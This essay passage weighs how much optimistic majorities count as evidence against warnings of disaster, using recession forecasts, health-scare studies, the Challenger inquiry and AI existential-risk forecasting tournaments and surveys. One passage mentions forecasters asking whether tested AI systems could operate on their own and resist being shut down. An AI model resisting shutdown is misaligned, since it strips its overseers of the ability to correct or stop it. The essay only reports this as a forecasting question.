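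People had argued about the same issue in the comments on an older post, *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, where 1a3orn asked pessimists for surprising predictions about something other than the end of the world. 1a3orn argued that someone who forecasts an asteroid strike should be able to say where in the sky to look for it, and that anyone who understands intelligence well enough to be 99% sure of doom should likewise be able to predict something definite.

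Another commenter replied that whether a claim is falsifiable depends on what one compares it with. If a dog is in a burning room, one person might predict that the fire will grow and kill the dog, another that the fire will go out, and a third that it will grow but spare the dog. As the room gets hotter, the heat is evidence for the first forecast over the second, but not over the third. Between the first and third, neither person has made a more testable prediction than the other. The commenter said that pessimists had similarly been right, when most people disagreed, that AI would become general and agent-like and that companies would race to build it.

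This is a good answer to anyone who calls only one side unfalsifiable. But the successful predictions support the forecast of doom less than they seem to. Others in the thread pointed out that the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made the main ones in the 1990s. A reader of Barnett and colleagues similarly questioned the credit given for predicting that AI systems would exploit badly designed rewards. In 1998, researchers had already described a system that was supposed to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal but rode in circles, because they had rewarded it for approaching the goal and not punished it for moving away.

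*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the Mechanize essay, accepts that the pessimists' theory is hard to falsify but notes that sceptics also disagree with each other about why AI will be safe. It concludes that much of the disagreement comes from people's starting probabilities, which seems right. If the charge of unfalsifiability succeeds, a forecaster's confidence has to come from her starting probability and her theoretical arguments. That makes a 99% chance of doom much harder to defend than 20%, but it doesn't show that doom is unlikely. As S.K. points out, 20% would still be ample reason not to build such a system.

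### Prophets of doom

Barnett and colleagues say that the book's methods resemble theology more than science. Others go further and dismiss all such warnings because there have always been prophets of doom. That argument runs:

1. If no disaster is coming, some people will still predict one.
2. They are no more likely to do so if a disaster is coming.
3. So their alarm is no evidence of disaster.

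This argument is the case for ignoring the chorus with the roles reversed, and it needs the invariance claim to hold for alarm. Step 1 alone only limits how much an alarm can raise the probability of failure. If a sound dam has a 0.9 chance of alarming somebody, then learning that somebody is alarmed can raise that probability from 50% to at most about 53%. But this limit applies only when all we learn is that somebody is alarmed. An alarm from the dam's own inspector, who has approved forty other dams, might be far more likely if the dam were failing than if it were sound.

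A pessimist who says "they would be cheerful anyway" can't object in principle when an optimist says "you would be gloomy anyway". Both could be right, and then neither the cheer nor the gloom is evidence. If only one of them is right, that person has to show it from how people have reacted to real and imaginary dangers, not by pointing out that the other side is always there.

Optimists can also dismiss their critics in advance. Saying "They will tell you that the next AI system is the dangerous one, as they always do" prepares people to ignore the next warning, regardless of its content. A fair version would cite the earlier warnings and their stated probabilities.

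### How much a false alarm should cost

A warning of a small risk is not wrong just because nothing happened. Scott Alexander gives an example in his Astral Codex Ten post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. Some people feared that each new type of weapon the United States sent to Ukraine might provoke Russia into using a nuclear weapon. Suppose there are two theories, each with a starting probability of 50%. Under the first, each delivery has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear attack, and under the second, it has no chance. After three deliveries without an attack, the likelihood ratio of the first theory to the second is 0.98³, or about 0.94, so the first theory's probability should fall only to 48.5%.

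The table extends his sum to other risks and longer runs. In each case, the only rival view is that there is no risk.

| Risk the forecaster claims each time | Probability that she is right after 3 harmless outcomes | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% | 27% |
| 20% | 34% | 10% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A forecaster who claims a 90% risk should lose her audience's trust almost at once. Alexander imagines Penny, who says at every election that a Republican victory has a 90% chance of ending democracy. A listener thinks the chance is practically zero but finds Penny's estimate equally credible, so he settles on 45%. After three Republican terms in which democracy survives, his estimate should fall to about 0.09%. The more cautious forecaster keeps most of her credibility for a long time, but she eventually loses it too, because fifty harmless outcomes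 are still evidence against her.

Alexander is mainly concerned with dangers that grow. In his example, a doctor advises a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns him against 250 mg and 500 mg, and is wrong both times. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

A different set of doses shows why surviving earlier doses misled the patient. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless up to 1,000 mg. Otherwise, the smallest fatal dose is equally likely to be any multiple of 100 mg up to 1,000 mg. The first dose, 100 mg, then has a 5% chance of killing him. If he survives every dose up to 500 mg, the probability that any dose in the range is fatal falls from 50% to 33%. But the risk from the next dose rises from 5% to about 6.7%, because that 33% is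 spread over only the five remaining doses. He is right to trust the doctor's general fear of the drug less, but he should fear the next dose more than he feared the first.

Astral Codex Ten applies this to AI. Critics of a California AI safety bill argued that people had been wrong to fear smaller AI systems and were now making the same mistake about larger ones. Alexander replies that it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous, so it makes sense to check again at each new size. He doesn't extend this defence to Penny, because nothing makes a coup more likely with each election.

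His reply is strong for the dangers he mentions, such as AI systems that can hack important computers or help terrorists, but weaker for the claim that AI will kill everyone. A sceptic can agree that more capable systems will do more damage and still doubt that there is any level of capability at which they would wipe out humanity, just as the patient could reasonably doubt that there was a fatal dose below 1,000 mg. Each harmless system should then make the sceptic slightly more confident that there is no such level, but it may give him little reason to feel safer about the next one.

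## How well optimistic majorities have tracked real danger

The invariance claim is about how people behave, so we can test it against the record of past warnings. We need to estimate both P(O|H), from how often most people were optimistic when somebody warned of a disaster that then came, and P(O|not-H), from how often most were optimistic when the predicted disaster never came.

Lists of famous failures supply only P(O|H). Suppose the engineer searches old newspapers and finds twenty dams that burst after somebody had warned about them. In eighteen cases, most people had said that the dam would hold, so P(O|H) is about 0.9. To judge whether their optimism was worth anything as evidence, she also needs to look at the dams that somebody warned about and that are still standing. The table shows three possible results.

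| Feared dams that held where most people had been optimistic | Likelihood ratio | P(H) after a chorus, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 48% |

Her twenty failures are consistent with all three rows of the table. Depending on the missing rate, a chorus of optimists could be a bad sign, no sign either way, or a weak good sign.

Data on how often feared disasters fail to happen is hard to collect, because a dam that someone worried about in 1974 and that still stands rarely makes the news. Lists of failed prophecies, which sceptics like, show that people raise false alarms, but not how often they raise true ones.

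### Economists before recessions

Economic forecasting supplies both rates, because forecasters publish a figure for every year, including the years when nothing goes wrong. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares growth forecasts with actual growth in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defines a recession as a year in which output fell. The data cover 1,306 country-years, of which 153, or about 12%, were recessions. The paper uses the average forecast of private economists, which the firm Consensus Economics collects every month, and the forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes each April and October.

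Let H be the claim that a country will be in recession in a given year, and let O be the observation that private economists' average forecast for that year is growth. In April of the year before, the average forecast predicted only 5 of the 153 recession years. By October of the recession year itself, it recognised 118. False alarms rose from 8 to 33 over the same period. The table gives the likelihood ratios calculated from these counts. The prior probability of H, based only on how common recessions are, is 12%.

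| Date of the forecast | Growth forecast, recession years | Growth forecast, other years | Likelihood ratio | Chance of recession if economists forecast growth | Chance if they forecast a recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 148 of 153 | 1,145 of 1,153 | 0.97 | 11.4% | 38% |
| October, year before | 139 of 153 | 1,135 of 1,153 | 0.92 | 10.9% | 44% |
| April, same year | 69 of 153 | 1,126 of 1,153 | 0.46 | 5.8% | 76% |
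| October, same year | 35 of 153 | 1,120 of 1,153 | 0.24 | 3.0% | 78% |

When economists are looking a year ahead, their optimism is almost no evidence against a pessimistic forecast. Its ratio of 0.97 is close to the 0.96 that the engineer first guessed for her letters, and would lower a 50% forecast to 49%. By October of the recession year, the same economists' optimism should lower a 50% forecast to 19%. The invariance claim is therefore nearly true of economists looking a year ahead, but badly wrong about the same economists eighteen months later.

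Even the early forecasts probably carry some information. Economists forecast a recession thirteen times in the April of the year before, and were right five times. If their forecasts had been unrelated to the outcome, they would have been right once or twice, and would have reached five only about one time in eighty. This calculation treats the countries as independent, but slumps spread from one to another, so the 153 recessions amount to fewer than 153 separate tests.

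The table also treats any forecast above zero as optimistic, so an economist who cuts her forecast from 3% growth to 1% still counts as an optimist, though she has given a warning. An and colleagues found that average forecasts for recession years began to fall below the usual level around the middle of the year before. A careful reader could therefore have learned more than the first two rows suggest, but it is hard to say how much more. Economists lowered their forecasts between April and October of the year before in 134 of the 153 cases, but the average forecast drifts down across all years. We would need a matching count for ordinary years to know how unusual those cuts were.

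Multiplying the four ratios overstates how much optimism on all four dates lowers the estimated risk of recession. Economists who still forecast growth in October of the year being forecast had nearly always forecast it earlier too, so the four forecasts together are about as informative as the last one alone, which lowers the risk from 12% to 3%. Multiplying would lower it to 1.3% by counting much the same evidence several times. Adding the IMF's forecasts helps little, because they missed 147, 136, 72 and 40 of the recessions on the four dates, almost the same numbers as the private economists' forecasts. The two sources together therefore amount to hardly more than one independent opinion.

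An and colleagues suggest that forecasters lack either the information or the incentive to predict recessions, since a wrong call may hurt a forecaster more than a right one helps. But the forecasters missed booms too. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low, so they probably weren't just wishful thinkers. They expected most years to be normal, and most years are. Their optimism mainly reflects this base rate. If a pessimist has already used it in her forecast, their optimism gives her little reason to lower her estimate of the danger further.

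Later evidence is mixed. By April of the recession year, private economists had missed 45 of the 70 recessions before the Great Recession of 2008–09, but only 24 of the 83 in the later period. That looks like improvement, though An and colleagues do not split the false alarms by period, and many of the later recessions were probably part of one worldwide slump. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a longer count of IMF forecasts, going back to 1988, by an analyst named Brigden. By the spring of the year of a downturn, the IMF was projecting 111 slumps, fewer than a quarter of those that happened. In the sample from 63 countries, the IMF had caught just over half by then. Brigden's count puts P(O|H) above 0.75 in the spring, so the likelihood ratio must be above 0.75 too. On his figures, spring optimism in the recession year is much weaker evidence than the table's ratio of 0.46 suggests.

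Optimism may even raise the risk. Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found that recessions and fiscal problems are more likely in countries where past growth forecasts had been too optimistic. They used a statistical method meant to separate cause from coincidence, and concluded that the optimism was partly responsible. A government that expects fast growth might, for example, borrow too much. This is the one good reason to treat a chorus of optimists as a bad sign, but it is hard to apply at the time because a reader can't easily tell whether a forecast is too high until the growth figures come in.

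These results apply only partly to other disasters. Economists see a recession about one year in eight and can learn from their mistakes, whereas a dam specialist may never see a dam fail. Economists' later forecasts also improve largely because a recession is visible while it is happening. By October, factories have closed and tax receipts have fallen. If a dam fails slowly, the town will also see warning signs, such as muddy water in the street, and anyone who is still optimistic then will be worth hearing. If it fails in an afternoon, all the optimism will have come before such signs appeared, so it will be less informative.

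### True warnings and false alarms

An and colleagues included every year in their count, whether or not anyone had warned of trouble. Other researchers have started from the warnings and checked how many came true.

Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book of the same name by Allan Mazur. Mazur examined 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, taken from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977. He chose old cases because scientists had had time to find out who was right. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken.

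58% of the warnings were true, though with only 31 cases the underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 41% to 74%. Mazur found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true when they appeared in isolation than when the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference (a likelihood ratio of about 1), and warnings that journalists or campaigners had pushed hard were as likely to be true as any others.

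The pesticide DDT fits Mazur's rules badly. Rachel Carson, who made its dangers famous, wrote as a journalist rather than from a research institution, and her readers still remembered several other scares. The rules describe odds, and Mazur found them in the same 31 cases he used to illustrate them, so they would need a test on new cases. His sample also leaves out warnings that never became controversies. Lawless could not list warnings that outsiders laughed at and everyone then forgot, and the chorus of optimists was strongest in those cases.

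The European Environment Agency had the opposite shortage. Its first collection of case studies on early warnings contained only real dangers that governments had ignored, and when its editors invited industry to submit false alarms, no suitable example arrived. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's second collection, set out to fill the gap. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case as genuine only if it met two conditions:

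- Regulators had acted against the suspected risk.
- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

Four of the 88 cases passed. In about a third of the 88, the evidence pointed to a real risk, and in another third scientists had not settled the matter. In most of the rest, no regulator had acted, critics had looked at only one of several risks, or preventing one risk would have created another.

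The study's count of 4 false alarms in 88 cases can't show how often alarms are false in general, because critics of regulation had picked out the cases. That selection should make false alarms more common among them than among warnings in general. But the study's definition of a false alarm strongly biases the count downward, because it excludes cases that scientists haven't settled and alarms that governments ignored.

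That second exclusion matters most for a study of optimists. In 1998 a paper on twelve children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The paper frightened many parents, but health agencies around the world kept recommending the vaccine, and large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner leave the case out of their four because no government restricted the vaccine. That is reasonable in a study of over-regulation, but the case belongs in any estimate of P(O|not-H) because the alarm was false and the reassuring majority of experts was right. Leaving out alarms that the authorities did not act on undercounts the cases in which optimists were right.

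Whether an optimist was right depends on which bad outcome the forecaster specified, and a loose definition of the danger can also hide what the optimists got right. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because it harmed some sensitive forests, especially high-elevation spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. But the official assessment they cite found that most forest ecosystems were not then known to be suffering. Someone who said "acid rain will not destroy America's forests" was closer to the truth than its classification as a real risk suggests.

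One of the four accepted cases had an alarmed majority, and it shows that experts can agree too readily on alarm as well as on calm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19. Most members of the government's vaccine committee wanted to vaccinate the country as soon as possible, and they had a decent argument, since every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic. One member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but according to the minutes the committee never really discussed this. About 40 million Americans got the vaccine and some died as a result, but the epidemic never came.

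A warning that people act on can also look false afterwards. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon, can form substances that cause cancer. In 1978 American officials made producers use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of these substances. Critics later called the episode one of the greatest unfounded scares of recent times. Similarly, if the engineer's report leads the town to repair its dam, the dam will hold and people will count her forecast as wrong.

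This affects both rates. Somebody may have prevented the disaster where most people were worried, but probably not where most were calm. If so, optimism will precede many disasters in the record partly because it kept people from preventing them. A fair count would compare places that took the same precautions, which neither study does.

### Managers and engineers

These studies record which warnings were true, but not how many people were calm about each one. The investigation of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in January 1986, recorded both optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the same machine's safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while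 managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The record of earlier solid-fuel rockets supported the engineers, since 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that those rockets carried no crew, and that because the Shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

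NASA flew the Shuttle 110 more times between the loss of *Challenger* in 1986 and the program's end in 2011, and lost one more orbiter, *Columbia*, in 2003. A single loss in 110 flights is about 330 times as likely if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 as if it is the managers' 1 in 100,000. NASA changed the Shuttle after 1986, presumably for the better, so if anything the later flights understate the risk the managers were estimating.

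Classifying engineers as realists and managers as optimists would be too simple. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall, a NASA centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

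The engineers' estimates differ by a factor of at least 100. The estimates rise as the person's stake in the engine falls, as you would expect if self-interest shaped them. But four estimates from one programme can't establish a pattern.

Feynman's account also shows how the managers stayed confident despite bad news. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints. The designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. In one case the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared them to people who see a crack a third of the way through a bridge's beam and feel reassured because the bridge is still standing.

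The managers also relied on the safe return of all 24 Shuttle flights before *Challenger*, but that record favoured their estimate over the engineers' by only about 1.3 to 1. When the managers said the Shuttle was safe, listeners learned very little about whether it was, because the managers had found a way to say so even when the seals were failing.

Still, *Challenger* is famous because it was lost, so the case bears only on P(O|H), the probability of optimism when the danger is real. Airline managers also say that their aircraft are extremely safe, and they are right, so a passenger who ignored all such reassurance because of the Shuttle would avoid safe flights.

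### Optimists and pessimists about AI

No AI catastrophe of the kind pessimists fear has happened, and nobody can yet say that one won't, so researchers can't compare cases where optimists were right with cases where they were wrong. They have instead studied whether optimists and pessimists persuade each other, and which group better predicts near-term events.

The largest attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in risks such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, from all causes. The median superforecaster gave 9% and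 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much, even though the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and the participants had four months to discuss them. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians working from scarce evidence, but less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In line with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

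The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak support for the optimists, because someone whose own opinion is close to the average will find the average easy to guess, whether or not that average is right.

Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave more mundane explanations for the deadlock. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another blamed team loyalty. Half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which devotes a lot of attention to catastrophic risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so some of the specialists' pessimism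 may have come from how the organisers found them.

In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of a percentage. People who think extinction very unlikely may write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in many millions when asked for odds. If optimists are counted by their stated probabilities, changing the question format could therefore create or remove a chorus of them.

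The institute tried a more intensive version in the spring of 2023 and published it in 2024. It recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and asked them to spend eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, both sides could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

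If both groups had treated each other as peers, they would have met at about 13% by averaging their starting probabilities, or at about 2% by averaging their log odds. Neither group came close to either figure. Even the small fall among the worried had little to do with the debate. Of the six who became less worried, three said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4. That can be a sensible reason, since people may prevent a danger they notice, but it means that these participants became more hopeful because other people had become more worried.

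The groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI systems could operate on their own and resist being shut down. The organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The groups were much closer on a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with a median forecast of 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the worried group. So most of these optimists thought that one particular disaster would not happen this century, but still saw a substantial risk that AI would turn out badly in the longer term.

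### Scores on the near-term questions

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

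| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat the groups as rival hypotheses, the four ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists. But all four results came from the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Counted as one, they favour the specialists by about 3 to 1.

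The specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters on some other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The specialists also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did. They seem to have expected faster change in general, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on green technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

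The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on these questions and their forecasts of every long-term risk it examined. The superforecasters' general record is therefore not a reason to trust their low estimates of AI risk, nor are the four AI results a reason to trust the specialists' high ones.

The finding does not prove that there is no connection. With 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that did not happen, luck accounts for much of the difference between participants' scores and would hide a modest correlation. A link could also appear when the next questions resolve in 2030. And someone can be wrong about how fast AI will improve but right about whether it will kill people, because AI that improves quickly may still be safe.

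### Whether the AI chorus has stayed constant

If optimists about AI would say the same thing in any circumstances, their views should have changed little while the systems changed a great deal. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed published machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction did stay at about 5%. But respondents' expectations about timing changed much more. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would do every task better than people by 2060, and a year later they moved that date to 2047.

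Other opinions have moved too. In May 2023, many of the best-known AI scientists signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still about half in 2025.

The most recent evidence is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question the panel had answered in the summer of 2025. Panelists rated how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

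| Group | Average rating, 2025 | Average rating, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups roughly halved in nine months. Four months of paid argument in the tournament had produced nothing comparable. The tournament put a different question to a different panel, but the contrast suggests that events change these forecasters' minds more than each other's arguments do. Even so, about 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point.

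The panel's forecasts may still be too low. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. While the survey was open, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The rating measures the size of AI's effect, not whether the effect is good. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years, 58% of the experts and 70% of the superforecasters expected it to be positive, but only 42% of the public did. This is the reverse of the usual picture, in which insiders worry and the public is optimistic. However, these experts come from many fields, and a person can expect AI to do more good than harm while still thinking there is a real chance of disaster.

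Many optimistic AI experts seem not to have studied the case for worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, found that the experts least familiar with the central ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A single survey can't show whether learning the arguments made people worried or worried people were more likely to learn them.

The chorus has changed over time, except in the researchers' median estimate of extinction. Neither the changes nor that exception directly tests the invariance claim, which compares a world where H is true with one where it is false. A series of surveys follows a single world through time, and if a disaster is coming, it was coming in 2016 as well. The median estimate may have stayed the same because it doesn't respond to danger, or because the danger hasn't changed.

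Changes in opinion are just as ambiguous. If the people below the dam become worried whenever it rains heavily, the engineer can no longer say that they would be cheerful whatever happened. But if the rain worries them equally whether the dam is sound or failing, she learns from their worry only that it has rained, which she can see for herself. The same may be true of people who became concerned about AI after using an impressive chatbot.

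Their opinion would track the danger if they responded more strongly to signs that differ between the two cases. In the town, that would mean staying calm through a storm but worrying about muddy seepage in dry weather. For AI, one could survey the same researchers before and after particular safety experiments, some with alarming results and some reassuring, and see whether their estimates moved in both directions. Surveys so far have measured changes in opinion over months or years in which dozens of things happened at once.
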